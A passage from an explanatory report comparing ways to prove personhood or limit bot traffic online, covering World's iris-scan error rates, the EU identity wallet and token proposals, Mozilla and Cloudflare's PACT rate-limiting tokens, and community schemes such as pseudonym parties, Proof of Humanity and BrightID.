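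### Why a longer list rejects more honest people

The uniqueness check can fail in two ways. A false match occurs when a newcomer's code happens to be close to a stranger's, so the system turns an honest person away. A false non-match occurs when the system fails to recognize someone who has already enrolled and comes back.

Each person already enrolled adds a chance that an honest newcomer will be falsely matched and rejected. If N people are enrolled and the false-match rate is p, the chance of a wrongful rejection is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, which is close to N × p as long as that product is small. With 18 million enrolled and a rate of one in a billion, it is 0.018, or 1.8%. The first people to enrol faced almost no risk because the list was short, so the average over the whole list is about half that, or some 162,000 people wrongly turned away. With a billion enrolled and the same rate, 63% of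 honest newcomers would be rejected.

A larger list doesn't raise the chance of missing a cheat, because only the cheat's own earlier code can expose them. The harm falls on honest newcomers, and the remedy is a lower false-match rate. The simplest way to lower the rate is to demand a closer match. The US standards agency NIST measured the effect of doing this. Its largest trial compared 315,000 iris images with 3.9 million from people in a distant place, for a total of 1.2 trillion comparisons. The last column below applies NIST's measured rates to a list of 18 million, using one eye per person.

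| Largest distance that counts as a match | Measured false-match rate | Honest newcomers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 1 in 3.4 million | 99.5% |
| 0.32 | 1 in 24 million | 53% |
| 0.31 | 1 in 165 million | 10% |
| 0.30 | 1 in 2 billion | 0.9% |
| 0.28 | 1 in 40 billion | 0.05% |

Daugman notes that a cut-off strict enough to make false matches 10,000 to 100,000 times rarer less than doubles the number of missed repeat enrolments.

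The other remedy is to use both eyes, whose codes are almost independent. If the system rejects a newcomer only when both irises match the same enrolled person, the chances of a false match for each eye multiply. Daugman puts the combined chance at about one in 10²⁰ for a cut-off of 0.29 on each eye, low enough that 12 billion people could probably enrol without a single false match.

World's whitepaper compares this both-eyes rule with one that rejects anyone who matches on either eye, and finds that the either-eye rule becomes unworkable after a few million users. It quotes error rates from Daugman's earlier work of one false match in about nine million comparisons and one missed repeat in about 7,000. At those rates, with 18 million people enrolled, the either-eye rule would reject 98% of honest newcomers, and the both-eyes rule about one in 4.6 million.

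But the both-eyes rule is easier to cheat, because someone who wants a second World ID needs to escape recognition in only one eye. About one repeat attempt in 3,600 would succeed by luck on Daugman's figures. The rate would be about one in eleven on the figures the whitepaper quotes for a leading algorithm from the Japanese company NEC, which misses 4.5% of repeats per eye. That higher rate would be a serious weakness in a system meant to give each person one credential.

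Computing time also grows with the list. World says its graphics processors can make up to 50 million comparisons a second (Crowdfund Insider's *World ID Privacy and Performance Now Enhanced with AMPC* (2025)). At that speed, checking Maria against 18 million people takes about a third of a second. Enrolling a billion people one after another would take about 5 × 10¹⁷ comparisons, which would last more than 300 years, so World would need hundreds of times the computing power to finish within a year.

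### What the published error rates rest on

The whitepaper claims a false-match rate of one in 40 trillion. At that rate, Maria's chance of being wrongly rejected would be about one in 2.2 million today and one in 40,000 with a billion people enrolled, which is low enough that false matches would not be a serious concern.

The published test is much too small to confirm the figure of one in 40 trillion. Tools for Humanity compared 2.5 million pairs of images from 303 people and sorted every pair correctly. When a test of that size finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about one in 830,000. Even that estimate is optimistic, because 303 people make only 45,753 pairs of different people, so the test must have used the same irises many times. The images came from contributors and paid participants, not ordinary sign-ups. The whitepaper says that the dataset should be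 larger and more diverse. The figure of one in 40 trillion presumably comes from extending the measured curve far beyond the data.

Extending the curve is easier to justify for irises than for most biometrics. Daugman predicted the rates in the table above from theory, when image collections were too small to test them, and many specialists did not believe them. NIST's measurements later came close to his predictions across a range of more than a million to one. The measurements are good evidence for iris codes in general, but they don't cover the Orb, which uses its own camera and a longer code.

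World's own operation offers some indirect evidence that its false match rate is far lower than one in 830,000. At that rate, a newcomer would falsely match about 22 people on average on a list of 18 million, and almost nobody could enrol. It is harder to know how many honest people the system still turns away, because it cannot distinguish them from people trying to enrol twice.

The false-match rate also differs between groups. Irises of people of sub-Saharan African descent tend to have a coarser texture, which leaves less randomness in the code. Daugman estimates that this randomness ranges from 225 to 265 bits across ethnic groups. With one eye and a cut-off of 0.28, collisions become likely at 134,000 people at the bottom of that range and at about a million at the top. By the same formula, false matches are nearly 60 times as frequent at the bottom as at the top. Using both eyes makes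 the rate tiny for everyone, but any remaining wrongful rejections would be more common in some populations than in others.

### Tampered Orbs, stolen codes and unusable eyes

Maria cannot see what an Orb does with her pictures. World has published much of its software, including the Orb's core code and part of the code for its secure element, a chip that stores the device's private signing key (Blockworks' *Worldcoin continues gradual open sourcing by sharing Orb core code*). It later published the multi-party system. Experts can examine the design, but Maria can't tell from that whether the Orb in front of her runs the published code.

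A compromised Orb could keep copies of the images it takes. It could also enrol people who don't exist, and the uniqueness check would not catch them. A made-up code of random bits differs from every real one in about half its bits, so it passes as a new person. The only defences against invented people are the liveness checks and the signing key. INSS, a research institute at the US National Defense University, warns that hostile states could compromise Orbs and use false World IDs to run armies of bots. World could stop trusting a compromised Orb, though the real people who enrolled there might then need another scan. Putting Orbs in client offices makes them harder to guard.

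Critics worry more about theft. Privacy Guides' *Sam Altman Wants Your Eyeball* (2025) objects that even if World deletes every photograph, it still stores and processes the iris code somewhere, where thieves could take it. People can't change their irises as they would a stolen password. Splitting the code protects well against an outside thief, who would have to break into more than one operator. A thief with the code still could not log in as Maria, because the proof depends on the secret on her phone. But a thief who also had a good picture of her eye could use the code to show that she had enrolled.

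Her phone may be the easier target, since it holds both the secret and the encrypted images. If she loses it, she cannot enrol again, because her new scan would match her first code and World would reject her. World therefore needs a way to restore her credential that an impostor cannot use.

Some people cannot enrol reliably. Forrester lists eye disorders and dilated pupils among the causes of wrongful rejection. Someone with only one usable iris loses the benefit of the both-eyes rule. With 18 million people enrolled and the single-eye false-match rate that the whitepaper quotes from Daugman, that person would face an 86% chance of a false match, unless World set a stricter cut-off for them. People with no usable iris could not enrol, whatever identity documents they had, and a site that accepted only World IDs would shut them out.

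## The case for using government identity

Most people whose irises an Orb can't read still have an identity card or a birth certificate, so a state has already registered them as individuals. Supporters of government identity want to reuse that registration instead of creating a new one. If the state confirms that Maria is on its register, a site can be fairly sure that she is real and that it isn't counting her twice. The state may already have her photograph, but the check collects no new biometric data.

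Existing registers can also be much larger than World's list of 18 million people. SPID, Italy's login for public services, has 41.5 million registered users, and Poland's identity app has nearly 10 million, according to the tracker *Where each country in Europe stands on EUDI Wallet adoption* (October 2026). These people can't yet prove their personhood to the city forum, but someone has already checked who they are, which is the slow part.

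A state register also addresses SybilGuard's objection about sensitive information. Porcelli argues that residents have already given this information to their state and that websites never need to see it. SybilGuard's other objection, about worldwide trust, remains because a European register covers only Europe.

### The European Digital Identity Wallet

Regulation (EU) 2024/1183 requires each of the EU's 27 member states to offer its residents at least one European Digital Identity Wallet, a phone app that stores official documents, such as a driving licence, and lets the holder show them online. The wallet is free for individuals and optional.

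Each wallet contains its holder's person identification data (PID), a set of details such as name and date of birth, signed by the state. EU rules require each PID to be unique within the state that issues it. A 2025 European Commission discussion paper accepts that having a PID would be, in Porcelli's paraphrase, "a sufficient indication that the user is a human being", provided a rate limit prevents re-use.

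Maria wouldn't have to reveal her name. A site can request the PID without asking for any of the details in it, and the wallet returns only the signed credential and a proof that her phone holds the matching key.

The uniqueness rule stops at the border, however. Someone with two nationalities could presumably obtain a PID from each country.

### Who has met the deadline

All 27 EU states must offer a digital identity wallet by 24 December 2026. That is 24 months after the first detailed rules took effect, according to *Digital wallet, or the European Union Digital Identity application (EUDI Wallet)*, a guide from Estonia's Information System Authority (RIA). Euronews' *EU digital wallet* reported in September 2026 that only three states had done so.

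Denmark, France and Italy had wallets in public use by late October, but none had yet completed the EU's formal notification, and Denmark's app lacked some of the required functions. On 2 December the Latvian official Gatis Ozols said that practically no country would meet the deadline, because the Commission was still working on the certification requirements (Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026)). So probably none of the three had a fully certified wallet in early December.

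Germany plans to launch its wallet on 2 January 2027, and Latvia in the first half of that year. Estonia only opened its tender in May 2026 and expects to need about a year to sign a contract. Demand is also uncertain. Biometric Update reported in August that about half of Europeans had not heard of the wallet. Awareness may grow from the end of 2027, when businesses in fields such as banking and telecommunications will have to accept the wallet if they require electronic identification.

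### One issuer between the wallet and the web

EU rules let only registered parties request proof from Maria's wallet directly, so the forum and every other website that wanted proof of personhood would have to register with a national authority and obtain a certificate. Porcelli's Clear Human Web, a proposal last revised in October 2026, avoids this by putting a single registered issuer between the wallets and the sites.

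1. Once per epoch, say a month, Maria's browser asks the issuer for new tokens. The issuer asks her wallet for the PID without any details, along with a pseudonym that the wallet generates for this issuer.
2. The issuer checks the state's signature and makes sure that the PID is still valid. It records only the pseudonym and the number of refills, then blind-signs a fixed number of tokens.
3. When Maria visits the forum, the server replies with a list of issuers it accepts, and her browser sends one token.
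4. The forum checks the token and opens a session. Maria can read until the session ends without spending another.

The issuer changes its key at the end of each epoch, so old tokens expire. Search engines and other declared crawlers sign their requests instead of using tokens, and each site decides which crawlers to admit. A site's publisher also gets a blind-signed badge for the site's domain name. The badge shows readers that a person vouches for the site, but not that a person wrote its pages.

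A quota large enough for ordinary browsing also lets one person pose as many visitors. If Maria opens ten sites a day, she needs about 300 tokens a month. Every participating site accepts the same tokens, so she could also spend all 300 on the forum and appear there as 300 visitors. A smaller quota would prevent this but would also stop her from reading elsewhere. Porcelli says that for comments and votes, a site must be able to recognise and refuse a visitor without knowing their name, which the current design doesn't allow. The design could keep most undeclared bots from reading the forum's pages, but the forum could not use it to run the budget vote.

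### Five properties and seven adversaries

Porcelli sets out five properties that the design should have:

- **Admission:** a person with a PID vouches for every visit and for every site that joins.
- **Anonymity:** sites, issuers and the state don't learn who reads or publishes what.
- **Unlinkability:** nobody can connect two sessions by the same person, on one site or on several.
- **Limit:** within an epoch, a person can appear on any one site as at most a fixed number of visitors.
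- **Delegation:** a person may let a program act for them within that limit.

The table gives Porcelli's own assessment of how they hold up today against seven adversaries.

| Adversary | Properties that fail | Properties that hold with reservations |
|---|---|---|
| One curious site | None | None |
| Several sites pooling records | None | Anonymity, unlinkability, limit |
| A site working with an issuer | Admission, limit | Anonymity, unlinkability |
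| The state | Anonymity | Limit |
| A person who rents out their tokens | None | Admission, limit, delegation |
| A program acting for its user | None | Limit |
| Someone watching the network | Anonymity, unlinkability | Limit |

The worst case for sites is a dishonest issuer, because it can give tokens to bots without checking anyone's wallet.

The state can identify people only at enrolment, by running the issuer or obtaining its records. It can then match each PID to a resident and see who collects tokens and how often, but not which sites they visit, because the issuer signs the tokens without seeing them. Maria's network address still identifies her to anyone watching the network, such as her internet provider, unless she uses Tor.

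### What the wallets can't do yet

The limit is weaker than the table suggests because it applies to each pseudonym rather than each person. EU law already requires wallets to generate a separate pseudonym for each party that asks. But under the current technical plan, Maria can hold several pseudonyms at the same issuer, or delete one and create another. She has to present her PID again for each new pseudonym, but she then gets another full set of tokens, so ten pseudonyms would give her 3,000 tokens a month. She could also install more than one wallet.

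The issuer could try to count by the PID itself, which looks the same every time she shows it, but that sameness is a privacy flaw. Cloudflare explained in October 2025 that wallet credentials contain fixed elements, such as signatures and public keys, that colluding sites could store and compare. The EU's framework for the wallet aims for unlinkability, but it recommended credentials that expire quickly, which it describes as a partial solution, and otherwise relied on rules and enforcement to deter collusion. Digital rights groups still say that the safeguards aren't ready and that the wallet could make Europeans easier to track, according to Euronews' *One wallet, 27 systems* (2026).

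Single-use copies of the PID would mean that a person no longer presents the same data each time, but they would also stop the issuer from using the PID to count people. This privacy gain would make the per-person limit harder to enforce until wallets can limit each person to one pseudonym. The Commission has discussed such a pseudonym as a defence against troll farms. The framework still requires it, but no wallet offers it.

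Zero-knowledge proofs would protect privacy better than single-use copies, because the issuer and the state could not recognise the credential even if they worked together. But many designs for anonymous credentials need new kinds of signature, and Cloudflare points out that EU rules permit only approved cryptography. In October 2025 the approved list was limited to established methods such as the RSA and ECDSA signature schemes.

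The Longfellow scheme, by Matteo Frigo and abhi shelat, avoids this obstacle by working with the signatures that states already use. The phone proves that it holds a validly signed credential, that the credential has not expired or been revoked, and that it belongs to that device. The proof takes less than a second and requires no change by the state.

A Commission specification already describes how wallets can use Longfellow, but the published version reveals at least one detail from the credential. A personhood check would have to disclose something harmless until someone produces a version that discloses nothing. Longfellow is also turned off in the Commission's reference app, the open-source prototype that states can build their own wallets from. The app's underlying library includes Longfellow only as an option, documented for showing credentials in person.

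Longfellow proofs alone would not be enough, because the specification leaves out pseudonyms. An issuer that received only a Longfellow proof could not tell Maria's second refill from another person's first. Porcelli's long-term version computes a separate pseudonym for each site and epoch inside the proof, much like the nullifiers described earlier. Each person would then count once per site without a separate issuer, and the forum could hold its vote.

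### Age checks as a precedent

The EU has a similar arrangement for proving that a visitor is old enough to use a site. In April 2026 the Commission urged member states to make its age verification system available by the end of the year, and Denmark's app already includes age checks.

A dedicated provider sends the user's phone a batch of signed statements, for example that the holder is over 18. The phone can show each statement once, or it can use the preferred method, a zero-knowledge proof, which lets it reuse a statement. The site checks that the provider is on a public list of trusted providers, and doesn't have to register itself.

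Porcelli concludes that sites accepting personhood tokens need not register either. The registration rules cover parties that intend to rely on wallets to provide their services, and Porcelli reads this as excluding sites that receive only tokens. That reading is plausible, but the rules don't apply until 24 December 2026, so no regulator has had a chance to confirm it. A regulator might object that a site open only to token holders depends on wallets indirectly.

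The age system is less private in one respect, because its provider sees every statement it signs and could recognise Maria's if a site shared its records. A blind-signed token prevents this, since the provider signs it without seeing it.

When people hand over their documents at each check, one company can end up handling much of that information, as age verification in the United States shows. *Papers, Please*, which Minocha, Sheridan and colleagues presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2026, examined age verification on the web. Porcelli reports that it found a single provider serving more than 60% of the sites that verify visitors in US states with age-check laws. The provider often requires a photograph of the visitor's face, a government identity document and the name of the site the visitor wants to open, and this information may reach other companies.

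A provider in that position could list which people tried to open which sites. The study doesn't show that European wallets would do the same, but it is a good reason to keep whoever checks documents from learning which sites people visit. An issuer in Porcelli's design might well become just as dominant, but it would not have this information.

### People the register leaves out

Government identity excludes anyone the government hasn't registered. A refugee without papers could not obtain a PID, though they could enrol at an Orb. Porcelli concedes that the Clear Human Web would also exclude people from countries outside the EU and anyone without a suitable phone.

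The wallet is legally optional, but people have little real choice if a site accepts nothing else. The city could reduce the harm by letting residents verify in person at the town hall. A site with readers all over the world can't offer this, so it would need to accept several kinds of proof. Requiring a European wallet on such a site would block far more real people than bots.

### What a state can switch off

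A state can revoke a PID, often for good reason, such as when someone's phone is stolen, but it could also do so to punish a critic. *An Architecture for Distributed Digital Identities in the Physical World* (Mayrhofer, Roland and colleagues, 2025) warns that the operators of systems such as India's Aadhaar can block a person's identity, which it calls "personalized censorship". It also describes how attackers gained unrestricted access to more than a billion Aadhaar entries, a danger in any central database.

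In the Clear Human Web, revocation stops Maria's next refill but leaves her existing tokens valid until the epoch ends. With monthly epochs, she would have at most a month to use them. Longer epochs would give her more time, but would also give a thief longer to use stolen tokens.

Porcelli's long-term version doesn't remove this power. Today a government can't stop Maria from reading a newspaper's website by canceling her identity card, but it could if the newspaper admitted only people with tokens. The danger grows as more sites accept no other proof.

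### Residents who don't exist

A state could also sign PIDs for invented people and use them to run fake accounts abroad. Because the signatures would be genuine, a token issuer couldn't detect the fakes, and each invented person would get a full quota of tokens. Mayrhofer and colleagues assume that issuing authorities don't create fake credentials, and say their assumptions closely match those behind the European wallet.

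Issuers could publish how many people from each country have enrolled, which would expose a government that enrolled more people than it has residents. But if half of a country's 10 million residents had wallets, its government could enroll a million invented people and the total would still look plausible.

An issuer that distrusted a state could refuse that state's PIDs, but this would exclude everyone who really lives there. Separate national issuers would let each site decide which states to trust, but every token would reveal its holder's country. Porcelli leaves open whether the EU, individual states or the sites themselves should keep the list of trusted issuers.

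## The case for limiting traffic instead of proving personhood

Iris scans and identity wallets depend on a list of people. A website that only wants to stop crawlers from overloading it may not need such a list. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, is working on an alternative with Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and Shopify. Under their plan, Private Access Control Tokens (PACT), a site would learn that a visitor is under a limit the site has set, but not who the visitor is or even whether it is a person.

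In Mozilla's June 2026 design post *PACT*, the cryptography engineer Dennis Jackson argues that bots do harm because they work at a scale no person could. One spam comment posted by hand is a nuisance, but 50,000 posted by a program make the comments useless. Trying out stolen passwords and flooding a server with requests also depend on scale. Limiting how much each visitor can do would stop most of this abuse.

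The hard part is deciding what counts as one visitor. A bot that clears its cookies and changes its network address looks new, so it gets a new allowance. The limit has to rest on something an attacker can't easily get more of. Eyes and passports qualify, but so do paid subscriptions, phone numbers and, to a lesser degree, email addresses. Chrome's developers have proposed using the age of a visitor's browser profile, according to *Private Proof API*, a request for review by W3C TAG, the body that oversees web standards.

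Jackson's main example is a VPN, a service that relays its customers' traffic so that sites see the VPN's network address instead of the customers' own. Sites often block all VPN users because many customers share an address. If the VPN company vouched for its paying customers, a site could limit each customer's traffic separately.

The tokens in Jackson's design don't prove that a real person is behind a session, although The Next Web described them that way. A subscription shows only that somebody paid for it.

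### One visitor, step by step

Jackson calls a site that vouches for visitors an anchor, and the voucher an endorsement. A moderator sets the limits, and in the simplest case the site is its own moderator. Suppose crawlers are slowing down the city forum, so the city wants to limit how many pages each visitor can open. Maria pays for a VPN, and the VPN company is an anchor. With invented numbers, it would go like this:

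1. Maria logs in to her VPN account. Her browser picks a random number, the company signs it blind, and the browser stores the result as an endorsement. The company notes that it has endorsed her account this month.
2. She opens the forum for the first time. The forum sends her browser the list of anchors it accepts: the VPN company, a phone company and an email provider.
3. Her browser proves that its endorsement comes from an anchor on the list, and reveals the random number. The forum checks that nobody has used the number this month and records it, so she can't use the same endorsement there twice.
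4. The forum gives her browser a credential with a hidden counter, which starts at 20.
5. When she opens a page, her browser proves that the counter is above zero. This uses up the credential, and the forum returns a new one with the counter at 19.
6. If her visit looks ordinary, the forum adds 50 to the counter. If she opens pages faster than anyone could read them, it subtracts some, or returns no new credential, which ends her access.

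The forum can't use the credential to link Maria's morning visit to her evening one. The VPN company relays her traffic, so it can see which sites she connects to, but the endorsement itself wouldn't show which customer had used it, even if the company and the forum pooled their records. If she lets an AI agent browse for her, it can draw on the same counter, so she bears the consequences of what it does. A visitor without an endorsement could still get a credential by solving a CAPTCHA or creating an account, as they do now.

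A moderator can also serve many sites that share one counter. Good behaviour on one site then improves Maria's access to the others, and abuse on one can cut her off from all of them.

### Changing a number without reading it

The forum has to raise and lower a counter that it can't see. Anonymous Credit Tokens is one candidate scheme for doing this. A simplified version can use the same arithmetic as the membership proof described earlier, keeping only the remainder after division by 23.

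Maria's browser hides the counter by multiplying 2 to the power of the counter by 3 to the power of a random number, keeping only the remainder after division by 23. If the counter is 5 and the random number is 4, the two powers leave remainders of 9 and 12. Their product is 108, which leaves 16, and the browser sends the 16 to the forum. Every other counter would also give 16 with some random number, such as a counter of 2 with a random number of 3, so the forum learns nothing about the counter from it.

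To add 3 to the counter, the forum multiplies 16 by 2 cubed, which is 8, and gets 128, which leaves a remainder of 13. The browser would have got the same number from a counter of 8 and the same random number, so the forum has raised the counter from 5 to 8 without knowing either value. The forum then signs the 13. On the next visit, the browser hides the 8 behind a new random number, so the forum never sees 13 again. The browser also proves in zero knowledge that the hidden counter is the one the forum signed and that it is high enough.

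Each credential works once, and Maria can't spend from the next one until the forum returns it. Someone who spends one credit at a time can therefore have only one session running per credential, according to IETF's *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for ACT* (2025). This slows down bots, but it can also reveal who a visitor is. Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier (2026) warn in *Moderation of unLinkable Endorsements (MoLE) Architecture*, the draft specification for PACT, that a dishonest moderator could stall Maria in one session and challenge visitors in the others. A visitor who can't answer may be Maria, because her credential is tied up in the stalled session.

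### Hiding the anchor, and what that costs

If the forum knew who had vouched for Maria, it would know where she has an account. Someone vouched for by a newspaper, a clinic and a trade union would be easy to profile, and the combination might identify them.

Her browser hides the anchor with the same method it used earlier to prove that one of two listed keys was hers. The rows of the table are now the public keys of the accepted anchors, and the browser fakes every row except the real one. The protection depends on the list, because if the forum accepts only one anchor, it knows which one she used.

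Because the forum can't tell the anchors apart, it has to give everyone the same start. Suppose it would allow 100 pages to a VPN subscriber but only 10 to someone with an email address, which costs an attacker very little. Everyone then starts at 10, and the subscriber has to earn the rest by behaving well. The weakest anchor sets the limit because, as Schlesinger and colleagues explain, an attacker with E endorsements, each good for X requests before the moderator reacts, gets X × E requests in total. With 50 email addresses, that is 500 pages if everyone starts at 10, and 5,000 if everyone starts at 100.

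The forum also can't tell which anchor is letting bots in. Thieves who stole the email provider's signing key could produce unlimited endorsements, and the forum would notice the abuse but not its source. Mozilla proposes a remedy that resembles World's split iris codes. Each browser would send an encrypted share that identifies its anchor, and several servers would jointly compute a score for each anchor without learning which anchor anyone had used. In the July draft, the section on this remedy was only a placeholder.

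### From Privacy Pass to PACT

Privacy Pass began in 2018 as a way to spare Tor users some of Cloudflare's CAPTCHAs. A user who solved one puzzle received tokens to use instead of solving more. Apple now uses the protocol to admit people to its Private Relay and its cloud AI service without linking their activity to their identity, and the search engine Kagi uses it for private searches. These systems work partly because a few parties agreed in advance on who issues tokens and who accepts them.

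*Private Access Tokens* (Hendrickson, Iyengar and colleagues, 2021), a draft by engineers from Google, Fastly, Apple and Cloudflare, built on this idea. Apple deployed such tokens in 2022. According to Iyengar and Foote's post on Fastly's website, Apple demonstrated at the launch how readers could open the *Financial Times* website without a CAPTCHA. Each device gets a limited batch of single-use tokens, and Jackson credits the system with showing that such limits work.

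Apple's system relies on device attestation, in which hardware in the device lets its manufacturer prove what software is running. A device therefore qualifies only if the manufacturer controls it. The system also protects privacy only if the party vouching for the device doesn't collude with the party issuing the tokens, which nobody could guarantee if any website could play either role.

Google's Web Environment Integrity would have attested the browser as well as the device and operating system. A site could have admitted only the browsers on its list, which would have made it almost impossible to launch a new browser. Google abandoned the plan in 2023 after public opposition. PACT keeps the limited tokens but lets any website vouch for its users, without special hardware.

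### The drafts in late 2026

PACT is still a plan, which Google's Eric Trouton (2025) proposed for discussion at a web standards group in December 2025. According to Schlesinger (2026), an engineer at Google, participants at a May 2026 workshop hosted by Cloudflare in London most wanted to spare users from repeating the same checks on every site.

The companies announced PACT on 22 June without a launch date. Two weeks later, Schlesinger, Jackson and Thibault Meunier of Cloudflare posted their first drafts at the IETF, under the name MoLE. One of these, *MoLE Protocols* (2026), offers two ways to make endorsements and three to build credentials, but warns that the selection is "not final". The drafts have no official standing and expire on 7 January 2027 unless updated.

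Maria could get endorsements with her digital driving licence, using the Longfellow proofs described earlier. But if the licence's issuer took no part in PACT, it would not limit how many she could get, so Schlesinger and colleagues prefer anchors that take part.

Websites are unlikely to be able to rely on PACT soon, although Manic (2026), in *Cloudflare's PACT Is Not Live Yet*, advised their owners at the end of July to start planning for it. The IETF has since created a mailing list for MoLE, but the list is outside the working groups that write IETF standards. The IETF's announcements from 5 to 18 November include a new working group for another protocol but none for MoLE. Privacy Pass took from 2018 to 2024 to become a published IETF standard.

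### Less personal data, but some duties remain

PACT doesn't require an eye scan or an identity document. The anchor already has Maria's account, and the forum learns only whether she is under its limit. The forum's list of used random numbers is probably not personal data by itself, because neither the forum nor the anchor can trace a number to her. Her network address can still be personal data, as on any website.

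The anchor has more duties because it must record that it endorsed Maria's account this month. Without that record, she could collect endorsements without limit. The record concerns a known customer, so it is personal data, and the VPN company is its controller. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, the company would need a legal basis for keeping the record. It would also have to tell Maria about it, keep it secure, show it to her on request and delete it once it was no longer needed, possibly as soon as the month ended.

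The company collected her details to run a VPN, so it would have to justify vouching for her to other sites, which is a new purpose. Jackson wants this to happen in the background while people browse, which makes it harder to keep them informed. EU cookie rules may also apply, since they cover anything a site stores on a visitor's device. No regulator has had a working system to examine, so it is unclear how strictly these duties would apply. An anchor that asked for phone numbers just to issue endorsements would lose much of the privacy advantage.

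### Can attackers buy endorsements?

A critic who scans the internet for security research replied to the announcement the next day on the blog rud.is, arguing that valuable tokens will end up for sale. Some people would sell their own, and attackers would collect others from infected computers. Websites would then have to worry about dishonest issuance instead of dishonest requests, and fewer parties can detect dishonest issuance.

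PACT limits how much access each endorsement gives but not how many endorsements an attacker can buy. If each endorsement started with an allowance of 10 pages, a crawler that wanted a million pages would need up to 100,000 endorsements. The cost depends on the cheapest anchor the forum accepts, and the CAPTCHA route may be cheaper than any anchor. At the prices Ousat and colleagues found, solving 100,000 puzzles would cost between $10 and $500. The forum could give CAPTCHA users a lower starting allowance, since it can see that they had no endorsement, but this would also penalise honest people whom nobody vouches for.

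The critic expects the companies to respond to token farming by requiring attested hardware, which would bring back the problem with Web Environment Integrity. The July drafts don't require attested hardware, but they wouldn't stop a moderator from accepting only phone manufacturers as anchors.

### Who gets to vouch, and who gets left out

In June the companies had not said who could issue tokens, a decision the critic called the most important. The July drafts let each moderator choose its anchors. Jackson concedes that moderators without good information about new anchors would probably stick to familiar ones, which could create new gatekeepers.

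Browser makers would have some power too. Schlesinger and colleagues suggest that browsers could refuse to use an anchor's endorsements until enough people hold them, because people are easier to identify in a small group. This would protect privacy but make it harder for a small anchor to get started. Moderators also benefit from size, since one that covers many sites sees more of each visitor's behaviour. Cloudflare already protects many sites, so it would start with an advantage.

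The critic also expects an optional token to become compulsory without anyone deciding that it should. Once most visitors have tokens, each site has a reason to be more suspicious of those who don't. The Internet Archive, security researchers, Tor users and people with unusual browsers could then be shut out of much of the web. The drafts' partial safeguard is that browsers should sometimes decline to show a credential when a site doesn't require one. This would force sites to keep handling visitors without credentials, but it wouldn't help on sites that require them.

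Small browsers would be better off under PACT than under Web Environment Integrity, because they wouldn't need a manufacturer's approval. An archive could set up its own anchor to vouch for its crawlers, or sign its requests as declared bots do. Either way, each site would still have to agree to let the crawlers in. The Internet Archive may be able to get that agreement, but a researcher who scans millions of servers can't ask them all.

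### Why PACT can't count voters

Even if PACT worked perfectly, the forum couldn't use it for the budget vote. Every endorsement can become a separate credential, so Maria could get three by using her VPN, her phone contract and her email address. The forum couldn't detect this, because PACT hides which anchors she used. A couple who share one account might get only one credential between them. The same problem rules out PACT for a free trial or a public benefit that each person may claim only once.

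The forum could avoid this by accepting only the town hall as an anchor and having it endorse each resident once per vote. But the forum would then rely on the town hall's register of residents, so this would be proof of personhood again.

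## The case against a single gatekeeper of personhood

If a forum accepts only the town hall's confirmation of residency, one office decides who counts as a resident. Accepting only World IDs likewise lets World decide who counts as a person. Some critics want communities to confirm for themselves that their members are real. Others think that even a well-run credential is dangerous if each person can have only one, and would let people hold several.

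### One body, one place

A website can't make everyone take a test at the same moment, as Douceur's result requires, but a public event can, and each person has only one body to bring to it. Bryan Ford, a computer scientist at the Swiss university EPFL, proposed such events with a colleague in 2008 and called them pseudonym parties. *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* (2020) describes how one would work. Suppose the city holds one every three months:

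1. Everyone who wants a token gathers in a hall before noon, when the organisers close the doors.
2. People leave one at a time. Each shows a code on their phone, and an organiser scans it while a screen shows the running count.
3. The organisers publish the list of codes. Anyone who was there can check that the list is no longer than the number of people who walked out.
4. Each code is a token that stays valid until the next party. Maria can vote with hers once, and the forum can't tell which code on the list is hers.

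Nobody asks for her name, and she could wear a mask. If she loses her phone, she can start again at the next party.

Attendees can count heads themselves, so they don't have to trust the organisers. People in other towns can't check this way, and organisers could fake a video of a party that never happened. Ford proposes sending randomly chosen volunteers to parties in other towns, where they would reveal themselves only afterwards. All the parties would also have to close their doors at the same instant, or one person could attend two. Noon in one country is 3 a.m. in another, so the hour would have to change from one event to the next.

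Ford also proposes a defense against vote buying. Each attendee leaves their phone at a desk and enters a private booth, where a machine prints one real token and several fakes. The attendee knows which is real but can't prove it afterwards, so they can sell a fake and still vote as they like. Ford describes this part as unfinished.

The main drawback is the time it takes, because people must keep attending events to stay enrolled. A nurse who is on shift during an event loses a quarter's votes. Ford suggests that people who can't come could agree to location tracking during the event to prove that they weren't at another one, which is an awkward remedy in a system meant to protect privacy. The method has hardly been tried. *Who Watches the Watchmen?* (Siddarth, Ivliev and colleagues, 2020), a review of community systems, mentions an EPFL project built on physical gatherings that had been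 inactive since 2018.

### Vouching by video and by acquaintance

Proof of Humanity replaces the hall with a public video. It runs on Ethereum, a blockchain (a ledger that many computers keep jointly). Maria would record herself speaking a set phrase, pay a deposit and find a member to vouch for her. For a limited time, anyone could challenge her entry. If an online court called Kleros found that the video wasn't genuine, she would lose her deposit and the challenger would collect a reward. A member who vouches for a fake also risks losing money and membership.

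So the court's jurors have the final say. Gangemi and Manzano Kharman (2023) explain in *Towards a Privacy-Preserving Dispute Resolution Protocol on Ethereum* that Kleros draws jurors at random, and that people who put up more of its tokens are more likely to be drawn. It rewards jurors who vote with the majority and fines the rest, so a juror does best by voting the way they expect the others to vote, which is usually but not necessarily the truth. Kleros had settled more than 1,500 disputes of all kinds by 2023, so the process works, but wealthier jurors have more influence.

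Maria also gives up her privacy, since the video must stay public for others to check. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, warned in *What do I think about biometric proof of personhood?* (2023) that checks using ordinary cameras might stay secure for only another year or two, a period that ended in 2025.

BrightID asks for no public video. Members join a group video call and confirm that they have met one another, and software examines the resulting map of who knows whom. The method assumes that fake accounts can easily vouch for each other but have few links to real people. In a simplified version, 100 real members start with one point of trust each, and an attacker's 500 fake accounts start with none. In each round, every account passes its points along its links. If 1% of the real members' links lead to fakes, about 1% of their points go to fakes each round. After five rounds,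 each real member still has about 0.95 points, and each fake has about 0.01.

Ford points out that attackers can avoid this trap by not linking their fake identities to each other. Someone could join one call as wren84 in March and another as finch21 in April, with different people each time. The others on each call would honestly vouch for a person they had met, and the map would show two ordinary newcomers.

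Joining is also hard for people who don't know any members. "It's hard for me to connect with people to create the social graph," one BrightID user complained in an app review quoted in *Personhood Credentials* (Ide and Sharma, 2025). Members also reveal who their contacts are.

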